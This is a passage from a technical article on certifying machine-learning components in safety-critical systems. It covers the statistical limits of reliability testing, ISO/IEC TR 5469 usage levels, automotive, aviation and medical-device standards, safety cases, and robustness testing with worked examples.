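Strong prior beliefs change the answer, but the test then contributes little to it. In another of their examples, the engineer needs an even chance of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand. The engineer must have more or less believed before the test that the system would run for a million hours without failure.

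Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take an average of 1.1 million years to appear with one unit on test, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

Butler and Finelli also examined whether debugging could shorten the process. Reliability growth models extrapolate from how a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. Using data from six experimental programs, they calculated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because frequent bugs appear first, leaving the rare ones. In one set of data on large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only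 once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives one input a month and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes 16 days. They warned that this was optimistic, partly because someone has to check whether each answer is right. Checking the answers is the main difficulty for a triage model. A computer can score a million old records quickly, but experienced nurses would have to supply the correct scores, and the records would have to resemble future patients.

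Daniels and Tudor object to the assumption of a constant failure rate. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. They add that any change to the software restarts the count of failure-free hours unless the developer can justify keeping the old data. Both objections apply strongly to trained models, which developers often retrain. Years of good results from the triage model before the software update would have given no warning of what followed.

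### What architecture and prior evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing systems so that no single piece of software needs a very low failure rate. Their example was British guidance for nuclear power, under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability the system needed.

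Suppose that hydrogen leaks reach a concentration of 4% once in ten years, and that the shutdown system fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. An unchecked leak then occurs once in 10,000 years, or about once in 88 million hours. Confirming that rate directly would take 30,000 years of testing. Engineers can instead estimate how often leaks happen from operating records and check the shutdown system with 3,000 simulated leaks. However, the simulations must resemble real leaks, because a system that misses fast leaks could pass if the simulated ones were all slow.

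TR 5469 describes several protective architectures, including backups, limits on a model's outputs and redundant models. Redundancy is harder to rely on, because multiplying two models' failure rates gives their combined failure rate only if they fail independently, and experiments cannot confirm independence at very low failure rates.

Prior evidence also helps, but only to a limited extent. If a development method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success on the next one at (n + 1) / (n + 2), assuming that the projects are similar and that there is no prior opinion about the method. Ten successes out of ten give 92%. A long test without failures raises confidence further, but not nearly enough to support a failure rate of one in a billion.

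Almost two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made far more simulated testing possible, so the doubt was now whether the simulator and the method of judging answers were correct. They also denied having set the universal numerical limit that some readers had assumed. What engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence available.

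They added that good development practice is mainly evidence that a program contains no faults at all, and is weak evidence that it meets a particular failure rate. An argument from good practice could work for a short, conventional shutdown program, but it is little help with a triage model already known to be wrong for 8% of patients.

Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what they could claim by following its recommended practices. Following the practices for SIL 3 does not by itself show that software achieves the SIL 3 failure rate. Ordinary software had this problem long before safety systems used neural networks.

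### Technology classes and usage levels

Clause 6 of TR 5469 gives an example classification based on how well existing standards cover the technology and how close the AI is to the safety function. The document doesn't set new failure rates for AI.

There are three technology classes:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review the technology under existing functional safety standards. A simple formula whose coefficients they set by hand would usually qualify.
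- Class II: existing standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- Class III: existing standards do not work, and nobody knows of additional methods that would be sufficient.

One product can contain components from several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III. The boundary between Classes II and III depends on what methods are available, so new research could move an unchanged technology from one to the other.

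A model can also move into Class I if engineers can extract what it has learned and verify it. Fresz and colleagues asked 15 experts in AI and certification how much current explanation methods help. They concluded that these methods can reveal biases and faults during development but will probably have limited effect on certification, which requires complete and correct information. Large neural networks are therefore unlikely to reach Class I soon.

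The usage levels describe the AI's role. The examples below apply them to hydrogen bunkering.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system; automated decisions possible | A model closes the valves |
| A2 | Part of the safety system; no automated decisions | A model diagnoses faulty gas sensors |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A model helps write the shutdown program |
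| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot make automated decisions | A model helps design a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model changes how often the shutdown system has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A model plans deliveries on a separate computer |

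Together, the class and the level determine what engineers can do:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Apply the methods of existing standards | Work out an "appropriate set of requirements" for the level | No sufficient methods known in 2024 |
| D | Apply the methods of existing standards | Apply the methods of existing standards | Apply the methods of existing standards |

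At levels A1 to C, the model may learn only during development, while at level D it may keep learning in operation. Level D is very attractive to developers because they can use even a technology that nobody knows how to make safe, provided that it cannot affect the safety function.

Most of the difficult work is in the Class II cells. They use the word "appropriate", which also leaves Article 15 of the AI Act so open to interpretation. TR 5469 gives engineers a procedure for deriving the requirements and many possible techniques, but no finished list for each level.

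### The three-stage realisation principle

Clause 7 of TR 5469 sets out that procedure. It divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data and from people, and processing inputs to produce outputs. For a typical machine learning system, these correspond roughly to collecting examples, training the model and running it. The division is meant to make engineers examine the data as well as the program, and is not a complete development process.

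At each stage, engineers choose the properties they want, break these down into more specific topics and select methods to address each topic. They derive acceptance criteria, such as a limit on the model's estimated uncertainty, from these methods. An overall argument, which can take the form of a safety case, then has to show that meeting the criteria reduces the risk to a tolerable level. A common test is whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

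For triage, one desirable property would be that the training records resemble the hospital's own. Engineers could check this by comparing how often each breathing rate occurs in the two sets and setting a limit on the difference, though they would have to choose that limit without guidance from the procedure.

### Applying the scheme to hydrogen bunkering

Flehmig and colleagues designed a system that forecasts how a hydrogen leak will spread, so that operators can slow the fuel flow or increase ventilation before the shutdown system has to act. Ordinary sensors show only the present concentration. Once any sensor reads more than 0.9% hydrogen, seven small neural networks use the first ten seconds of readings to estimate the leak rate. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a range of uncertainty to each prediction, then forecasts the concentration around the room.

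The forecast is only advisory. A conventional controller runs the emergency shutdown system independently and triggers it at 4%. Another component checks the incoming data for problems such as missing values, and a monitor flags inputs unlike the training data.

The three stages help show where the evidence is strong or weak. The data came from 22 experiments and 10 simulations, but six of the simulations reproduced experiments, leaving 26 distinct tests. All of them took place in, or simulated, a 5.8-metre channel with an open end. A real ship's tank room would have obstructions and probably fans, and the paper acknowledges that the trained model cannot transfer directly to one. Data are also sparse for leaks above 1 gram per second, for which the paper recommends manual supervision.

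The authors put each test entirely in either the training set or the test set, so that the model could not score well by recognising neighbouring readings from the same leak. For the same reason, a simulation that reproduces an experiment should go in the same set as that experiment. The leak-rate estimates were off by an average of 0.052 grams per second. The mean error, defined as the true value minus the estimate, was −0.023, so the model overestimated on average, which is the safer direction. The authors interpret this figure as a slight underestimate, which contradicts their own definition.

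The error in predicted concentration was about 1.8 percentage points when the model was given the true leak rate, and 2.5 points when it used its own estimate, as it would have to on a ship. The larger error is substantial compared with a danger threshold of 4%. The 95% prediction ranges averaged 12.8 points wide, so many forecasts near the threshold probably include both safe and flammable concentrations. The ranges were at least cautious, since they contained 99% of the measurements.

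The paper compares the error with the sensors' precision of 1 point. This is a useful benchmark, but an acceptance criterion should be based on the hazard. Such a criterion might limit how often the forecast stays below 4% when the real concentration is about to exceed 4%.

Flehmig and colleagues classify the system as usage level D because the shutdown system is separate and meets its integrity level without AI. However, TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system. The hydrogen forecaster is meant to lower that demand, but it could also raise it if operators waited because of a reassuring forecast. In the earlier example, if leaks reached 4% every five years instead of every ten, unchecked leaks would become twice as common even though the shutdown system worked as well as before.

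Level C therefore seems the better fit. This matters because a Class II model at level C must meet additional requirements and is not allowed to learn during operation. The paper's case for level D would be stronger if the engineers set the shutdown system's integrity level on the assumption that the AI might increase demand on it. They would also have to show that copying the shutdown system's sensor readings to the AI cannot disturb the originals, and account for the risk that a faulty sensor could give both the AI and the shutdown system wrong readings.

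Even so, the design is a sensible response to the limits of testing. If the forecaster closed the valves itself, it would be at level A1, and its developers would need evidence for a failure rate per demand. Even if it had handled all 26 distinct tests correctly and trained on none of them, they could show with 95% confidence only that it failed in less than about 11% of leaks, and SIL 1, the lowest level, requires less than 10%.

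Operating experience could eventually add to the evidence. Functional safety standards allow a "proven-in-use" argument for existing software, based on documented conditions of use, a record of failures and an analysis of any differences in the new setting. Flehmig and colleagues suggest treating the training data as the documented conditions and using the monitor to keep the system within those conditions. They acknowledge that how to apply the argument to AI is still an open question, and that data-driven models cannot yet achieve the low failure rates that safety functions need.

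### From guidance to requirements in TS 22440

Because TR 5469 sets no requirements, ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to follow it. Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series.

All three parts cover the same uses of AI as the technical report:

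- AI inside a safety function
- conventional safety functions that protect a system controlled by AI, much as the shutdown system protects the hydrogen operation
- AI tools for developing safety functions

The series applies to all types of AI unless it states otherwise, and it includes specific details on machine learning. Part 3 also covers how security threats can affect safety.

Work on functional safety standards for AI is still at an early stage. Part 1 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* entered the work programme in May 2024. Part 3 reached the committee draft stage, and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Flehmig and colleagues also describe the specification as a committee draft, and found no finished standard for putting AI into safety-critical systems.

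DIN's entry for Part 1 states that engineers should use Part 1 with the applicable functional safety standards. The integrity levels in IEC 61508 would therefore still apply, and they would still be difficult to demonstrate. Part 1 could still help engineers working with Class II technology if it specifies which extra methods and evidence each usage level needs, since they currently have to work that out themselves.

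## What standards for cars, aircraft and medical devices add

Carmakers, aviation authorities and medical device regulators have been extending their existing methods for deciding whether a product is safe enough to use to cover machine learning, without waiting for TS 22440. Their rules can be more specific than the general ones because they concern known products. A committee on road vehicles can discuss pedestrians, low sun and wet roads, whereas the lawmakers who drafted Article 15 needed wording that would also apply to triage software.

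### Cars that cause harm without a fault

ISO 26262 is the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, with its own integrity levels. It covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake, and assumes that a function is safe as long as it works as intended.

That assumption fails for cars that rely on sensors and software to understand their surroundings, so ISO (2022) published a second standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. One of its examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes hard on a highway, which can happen even when the camera, computer and brakes are all working properly.

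ISO 21448 traces such an event to a functional insufficiency, which is a gap in the specification or a limit on what the technology can do. A triggering condition activates the insufficiency. In the braking example, the insufficiency is the detector's limited accuracy, and the trigger is whatever made that sign look like a vehicle. ISO accepts that engineers could call the insufficiency a systematic fault, but the remedies differ. Every part works as designed, so engineers have to improve the design or restrict where the function operates.

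The standard also covers foreseeable misuse. Suppose a highway assistant steers wrongly while the driver isn't paying attention, and the camera that monitors the driver fails to detect this. Harm requires the two technical weaknesses and the driver's inattention to occur together, and the manufacturer has to consider that combination. Cyberattacks and deliberate abuse fall outside the standard.

Engineers sort scenarios by whether they know about them and whether the car handles them safely, as *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) explains. For a pedestrian detector, the four areas might look like this:

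| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An adult crosses at noon; engineers repeat the test after each change | Low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera; engineers add a sensor or restrict the function |
| Unknown | Nobody has thought of the scenario, but the car would cope | Nobody has thought of the scenario, and the car would not cope |

The bottom right cell is the difficult one. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, repeats an example from the standard in which detection software ignores a person on a skateboard because they move faster than the pedestrians in its training data. Once a tester thinks of skateboards, the scenario becomes known, and engineers can collect images of skateboarders and retrain the model.

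Nobody can rule out every unknown, unsafe scenario. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, manufacturers have to show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to encounter unknown, unsafe ones.

ISO 21448 leaves the definition of "sufficiently" to the manufacturer. An acceptance criterion sets the tolerable risk, which may be derived from accident statistics, and a validation target sets the test result that would support it. If the criterion were one dangerous false braking event per 100,000 hours, the formula from the previous section would require 300,000 hours of driving without one for 95% confidence, or about four months for a hundred cars driving day and night. A criterion can also be qualitative. For example, engineers can compare an unwanted tug from a lane-keeping system with a gust of wind, which drivers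 already know how to handle.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for machine learning

In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (November 2024), Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues concluded that car standards lagged behind general AI standards in how they treated a model's dependence on data and how they covered its whole life cycle. In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), which addresses both.

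It has a long clause on datasets. Developers analyse how the data could contribute to harm, write requirements for the data, and then design, collect, check and maintain the dataset. Verification and validation are separate steps. If the pedestrian detector's requirements said that 5% of images must show people moving faster than 10 km/h, developers could verify this by counting those images. To validate the dataset, they would have to check whether the people in those images resemble people on real streets. Another clause covers retraining, revalidation and reapproval after the car is on the road.

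Developers also have to turn safety goals for the car into requirements for the model. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the recommended starting points, including the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, a definition of its possible inputs, and weaknesses that appear in operation.

ISO states in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that detailed requirements are not possible because the uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so fast. The document therefore focuses on how to build a safety argument for each project. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* criticises the document for specifying what developers must achieve without showing how to verify or quantify it.

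ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that existing standards don't achieve this conversion for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but can ask a person to take over.

The conversion is hard because a detector's errors in successive video frames may not be independent. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of single frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the same person in ten consecutive frames would be 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. In practice, an unusual coat may cause the detector to miss the person in all ten, so the error rate per frame is a poor guide to how often the car will hit someone. ISO's catalogue already marks the document for revision.

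### Learning assurance for aircraft

Aviation authorities require a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be extremely improbable, which in practice means less than once in a billion flight hours. Developers of the software inside the system follow a process called development assurance, rather than having to meet a failure rate. The process becomes stricter as the consequences of failure get worse. Much of it consists of tracing requirements to code and back, but nobody can trace a requirement to a particular weight in a neural network.

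The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its extension of this process "learning assurance". In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA defined it as the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, that the component meets its requirements at a specified level of performance, and that it generalises and is robust enough.

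Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and testing going up the right. EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint project with the company Daedalean, turns the V into a W. For a model that recognises runways, the steps would be roughly as follows:

1. Developers set requirements for the model, then collect and prepare the images.
2. They train the model and verify what it has learned.
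3. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, which may use less precise arithmetic.
4. They verify the converted model, check the data and the learning independently, and return to the original requirements.

The second verification is there because a model can pass in the laboratory and behave differently on board.

All of this depends on a good description of where the model will operate. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, points out that developers must define an operational domain for the whole system and another for the AI component, but have no further guidance on how to do it. The paper proposes its own method.

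EASA would initially accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only in components below the two most critical development levels, A and B. It would accept unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, only at level D or below. Its reasons were that operational experience was limited and that accepted ways to meet the hardest objectives did not yet exist.

A separate scale describes how much authority the AI has. At Level 1 it assists people, at Level 2 it can act under their full oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a system that would fit Level 1 because it helps crews compare options during a flight while the pilot makes the decisions.

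The concept paper is guidance, and the binding rules are not yet in place. EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). They respond to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which contains Article 15. Ryan reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA also opened a new draft of the concept paper for comment. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026).

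Industry is writing the more detailed standard. SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, formed a joint committee in 2019. Its main project is a standard numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. A draft went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). A presentation that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target, but the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, example uses and an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

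### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

Retraining complicates any approval system because, as Ullrich and colleagues point out, even fine-tuning changes a model's weights and makes earlier proofs of its behaviour obsolete. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission for any change to a device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. If every retrained version went through that review, manufacturers would have a reason to leave an outdated model in use.

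In 2022 Congress gave the FDA another option, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both together. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission, provided that it follows the plan. The FDA's guidance on plans for AI-enabled software, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

- a description of the specific modifications
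- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, including how they affect one another

For the triage model, the description might cover retraining twice a year on records from new hospitals. The protocol might require the developer to test each version on 1,000 emergencies not used in training, and to release it only if it misses no more than 40, the original rate of 4%. A plan cannot change the model's intended use, so it probably could not extend the model from adults to children.

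This plan would not have stopped the failure in the first section, which began with a change to the hospital's records software. A broader FDA draft from January 2025 is more relevant because it covers the whole life of AI-enabled device software, including monitoring performance after release. Guidance of this kind contains recommendations, but the law behind the change control plans is binding. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for systems that keep learning. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined and documented them at the first assessment.

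Software that helps to make medical devices is subject to tighter control of changes than this. Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, examined models that look for defects in high-risk products such as pacemakers and heart valves. Manufacturers freeze these models before use and validate them again after any change. A common formula gives the number of defective parts that the software must catch, without missing one:

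n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(reliability)

For high-risk inspections, the typical values are 95% confidence and 99% reliability, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or 299 defective parts after rounding up. A good factory may not have that many defective heart valves. Manufacturers can make artificial defects, but the result applies to real defects only if the model treats both alike.

### The safety case

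ISO/PAS 8800 depends on a safety argument for each project, which engineers have long presented as a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a claim, such as "the car stops for pedestrians". The evidence is test results, calculations and records, and the argument explains why they support the claim. A defeater is a reason why the claim could be false or its support could fail.

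UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, centres its requirements for vehicles that drive without human supervision on the safety case. It lists many hazards and pitfalls that the developer must consider, but sets no pass mark for driving performance. An assessor independent of the development team reviews the case. The developer must also define safety performance indicators, which measure whether the case's claims remain true on the road.

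AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, applies the same approach to a machine learning component. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and a section of the argument. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues note that AMLAS is generic and does not start from the known weaknesses of AI. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) adds that AMLAS concentrates on development and does not fully explain how the component's argument fits into the case for the whole vehicle. SACE, a companion method with eight stages, covers the whole autonomous system.

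The AI developer OpenAI introduced safety cases in 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

### A short case for a pedestrian detector

Suppose a car's domain of use is city streets in daylight, dry or wet, at up to 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second). The main claim is that the detector recognises a pedestrian in the car's path early enough for the car to stop, in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters. The stopping distance is

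d = vt + v² / 2a

where v is the speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car needs 7 metres before braking starts and 12 metres to brake. The developers decide that the detector should begin to see people at 30 metres. That leaves 11 metres, or about eight frames from a camera that takes ten a second, in which to recognise someone. A reviewer then looks for defeaters.

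| Supporting claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| A range of 30 metres is enough | The calculation above | On a wet road, deceleration may be only 5 m/s²; stopping takes 26 metres and leaves fewer than three frames |
| The detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians | 3,000 test encounters without a miss | The team filmed 100 scenes and replayed each one 30 times with small changes |
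| The tests represent the domain of use | An audit of ages, clothing, poses and lighting | Everyone in the tests moves at walking speed |
| The detector works in the car as it did in the tests | A repeat of the tests on the car's own computer | The production car has a different windscreen, which distorts the image |

The developers can address the first defeater by requiring a range of 40 metres, which leaves about ten frames on a wet road, but they then have to repeat the tests at that distance. The second is more serious because, if only the 100 scenes are independent, the evidence supports a miss rate below about 3%, which is thirty times the claimed limit. The developers need new data with runners and skateboarders to address the third, and tests through the right glass to address the fourth.

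One defeater affects the main claim. If someone steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead, the car cannot stop in time, however good the detector is. The developers have to narrow the claim to people visible from 40 metres. The case for the whole vehicle must then show that the car slows down beside parked vans.

Schnitzer and colleagues recommend requirements that a reviewer can mark as met or not met, and the figure of 999 in 1,000 qualifies. They also warn that a fixed threshold for one component can create false confidence, because the threshold's effect on the safety of the whole system may be unclear. They want safety, AI and domain experts to judge the evidence together and record their reasons. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) cites a full-length safety case from 2023 for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians.

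### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. A team trying to show that a system is safe will tend to notice evidence in its favour and explain away the rest. She wanted engineers to try instead to show that the system is unsafe.

Her argument had a precedent in 2006, when a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but it missed the danger that caused the fire. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork.

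Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and having engineers who knew the aircraft write them. He also suggested calling them "risk cases" to change how people approached them. Defenders of the method add that prescribed tests are also open to bias, since a company working through a list of them wants to pass. With a written argument, an outsider can at least see which step to challenge.

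A more practical reply is to require developers to search for defeaters. Under Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, they must record doubts about each step and either answer them or openly accept the remaining risk. This helps, but a team under pressure to launch can fill a table with defeaters it already knows how to answer. In the pedestrian example, a reviewer would probably find the replayed scenes only if they could inspect the test files and had nothing to gain from the launch. UL 4600's performance indicators are a further check that doesn't depend on anyone's attitude, but they reveal a false claim only after the car is in traffic.

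### Who fixes numbers and who fixes processes

| Industry | Numbers | Processes |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Target rates for random hardware failures in ISO 26262; manufacturers set their own criteria under ISO 21448 | The search for hazardous scenarios, the dataset life cycle and the safety argument |
| Aircraft | Less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, for a whole system | Development assurance and learning assurance |
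| Medical devices | No general figure; each change control plan has its own limits | Review before sale, risk management and control of changes |

Aviation can use a single, very low limit on the failure rate because flight hours are a common unit, accidents are well documented, and authorities approve each type of aircraft before it enters service. Testing can't show that software meets such a low limit, so authorities rely on requirements for how it is developed.

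Carmakers can measure how often a chip fails, which is much the same in Oslo and Delhi, but how often a detector misses pedestrians depends on the streets, the weather and what people wear. ISO therefore notes that validation targets depend on the market and the conditions of use, and leaves manufacturers to set them.

Medical devices differ too much to share a single performance threshold. Missing 4% of cases might be acceptable in software that gives a radiologist a second opinion, but unacceptable in software that replaces the radiologist. The FDA therefore weighs benefits against risks for each device. Factory inspection has customary thresholds of 95% and 99% because the task is narrow and a manufacturer can produce defects for the test if necessary.

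## How robustness is tested and proved

A carmaker that sets its own limit on missed pedestrians still has to check whether its detector stays within that limit when the weather changes. The ISO/IEC 24029 series describes two main ways to do this for a neural network. Engineers can run the network on a sample of altered inputs and draw a statistical conclusion, or prove mathematically that its output stays acceptable for every input in a defined range.

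Part 3 of the series, the draft that separates robustness inside the domain of use from robustness outside it, covers sampling. The ISO/IEC catalogue lists it as under development, with voting closed, and the German listing, DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* (2026), gives February as the edition date. ISO and IEC do not appear to have published a final text. Part 2, which covers proof, became a full standard in 2023.

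### The test procedure in the draft

If the makers of the pedestrian detector want to add fog to its domain of use, they first have to describe the new domain using clearly defined attributes, as Part 2 requires. "Foggy streets" is too vague, but "daylight, with visibility between 100 and 1,000 metres" would do, because a tester can decide whether a given image belongs.

Next, the developers list the perturbations. The ISO/IEC draft describes two approaches. In the top-down approach, developers divide the domain into weather, lighting and road conditions and ask what can vary in each. In the bottom-up approach, they start with failures in the field and look for the conditions that led to them. The draft recommends the top-down approach at the start of a project. Developers using it would probably list fog, low sun and rain. They tend to learn about conditions such as condensation behind the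 windscreen on a cold morning from a failure.

The developers must then set thresholds and justify them before the assessment. If they set no threshold at the start, the draft lets them set one during development, based on a baseline evaluation. This is reasonable if the baseline is performance in clear weather, but developers who have already seen results in fog can choose a threshold that the model will pass.

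Developers must assess each perturbation separately where possible and then in "meaningful combinations". Separate tests show which condition causes a loss of accuracy, but combined tests are also necessary because losses don't simply add up. Fog blurs outlines, so the detector may rely more on the colour of clothing, while poor light removes colour but leaves the outlines. Either condition alone might lower accuracy by 2 points, and both together by 10. Developers can't test every combination, since ten perturbations give 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. The draft doesn't define "meaningful", so developers choose which combinations to test.

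Under the draft, test data should also be independent of the training data in meaning, which for a camera suggests new scenes rather than more frames from old ones. To test the effect of fog, developers can add artificial fog to clear images or compare separate sets of images from clear and foggy days. Adding fog changes nothing else in the image, but artificial fog may not look real. Images from foggy days also differ from clear ones in other ways, because cars have their headlights on and fewer people are out walking.

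After release, the organisation must regularly collect data that represent current use and apply the same thresholds, at intervals set by the risk assessment. A daily check could have caught the overnight update in the triage example, but an annual one would have been almost useless. If a network keeps learning, developers must test each updated version on both the new data and the old. This would show, for example, whether a detector that had adapted to winter had become worse in summer.

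### Four properties

The 24029 series names four properties that robustness can involve. For the triage model, they would look like this:

- Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same. "Chest pian" should get the same score as "chest pain".
- Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies. A heart rate that is wrong by two beats a minute might be allowed to move the score by one level at most.
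- Relevance concerns which inputs influence the output, and whether that influence is acceptable. A correct score that depended mainly on how the nurse abbreviates words would be suspect.
- Reachability is whether an agent that uses the network can get into a particular set of states. If software assigned beds from the scores, engineers could ask whether it might ever leave an urgent patient without one.

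A model that gives every patient a score of 3 is perfectly stable, so stability is useful only together with evidence that the scores are right.

The definition of sensitivity in Part 2 appears to contain an editing error. ISO/IEC (2023) added a note stating that a more sensitive network is less likely to change its outputs when the change in the input is informative. This contradicts the definition, and the 2022 draft stated the opposite. A supplier who advertises "low sensitivity" should therefore explain what the term means.

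The other two properties are harder to test statistically. To test relevance, a person has to judge explanations of individual outputs one at a time, and the draft warns that generalising from these judgements amplifies the reviewer's bias. To test reachability, engineers have to test whole sequences of actions, and a rare sequence that ends badly may not appear in the sample. The draft recommends statistical methods for reachability only when the range of possible outputs is small.

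### The main measures

| Measure | What engineers calculate | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Loss of accuracy, or of another suitable metric, between normal and altered conditions | Robust if the drop is below the threshold |
| Targeted test | Share of cases in which the system responds wrongly to a defined change | Robust if the failure rate is below the threshold |
| Statistical reliability | Estimated probability that a change breaks the required property | Robust if the probability is below the threshold |
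| Separability | Estimate of the smallest change that would alter a decision | Only for comparing networks |
| Curvature | How sharply the surface formed by the network's outputs bends | Only for comparing networks |

To measure a performance drop, developers need the correct answer for every test case. Many targeted tests don't require correct answers, because engineers can compare the outputs before and after changing the input. The triage developer could have taken 1,000 old records with blank breathing rates, set each blank to 16 and counted how many scores changed, without asking a nurse to rescore anyone.

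Statistical reliability methods are useful when failures are rare. To show by ordinary sampling that camera noise changes a decision at most once in a million images, engineers need to test about 3 million images without a failure. One method the draft suggests, multi-level splitting, reaches rare cases in stages. Engineers generate 1,000 noisy images, keep the 100 that come closest to changing the decision, generate 1,000 more around those, and repeat. If a tenth of the images in the sixth round change the decision, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, from 6,000 images. The estimate holds only for the kind of noise the engineers generated.

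The draft also accepts measures of a model's uncertainty. One is entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. Another, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same input through the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. These measures are weak evidence of robustness, since the triage model might well have been very confident about the collapsing patients whose records showed normal breathing.

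To measure adversarial robustness, testers search for small changes to the input, up to a fixed maximum size, that cause mistakes, and report the misclassification rate. The result depends on how hard they search, so a low rate after a weak search may only mean that they missed changes that cause mistakes.

### Two worked tests

A pedestrian detector is correct on 96% of clear images and 91% of foggy ones. Its developers allow a drop of at most 3 percentage points, so it fails with a drop of 5. Its error rate rises from 4% to 9%, which better shows how much worse it performs in fog.

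The number of test images also matters. If the developers added fog to 200 images, the detector might get 12 wrong that it previously got right, and 2 right that it previously got wrong. The 95% range for the true drop would then be about 1.4 to 8.6 points, which includes values on both sides of the limit. With 1,000 images and the same proportions, the range narrows to between 3.4 and 6.6 points, and the failure is clear. The draft's rule compares the measured drop with the threshold and includes no margin for chance, so a detector with a true drop of 4 points would pass the 200-image test about one time in four.

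The second test counts failures. If the detector handles 3,000 independent test cases without one, the bound is the same as for the hydrogen shutdown system, about one failure in 1,000 with 95% confidence. It comes from setting the chance of a clean run at failure rate p equal to 5%:

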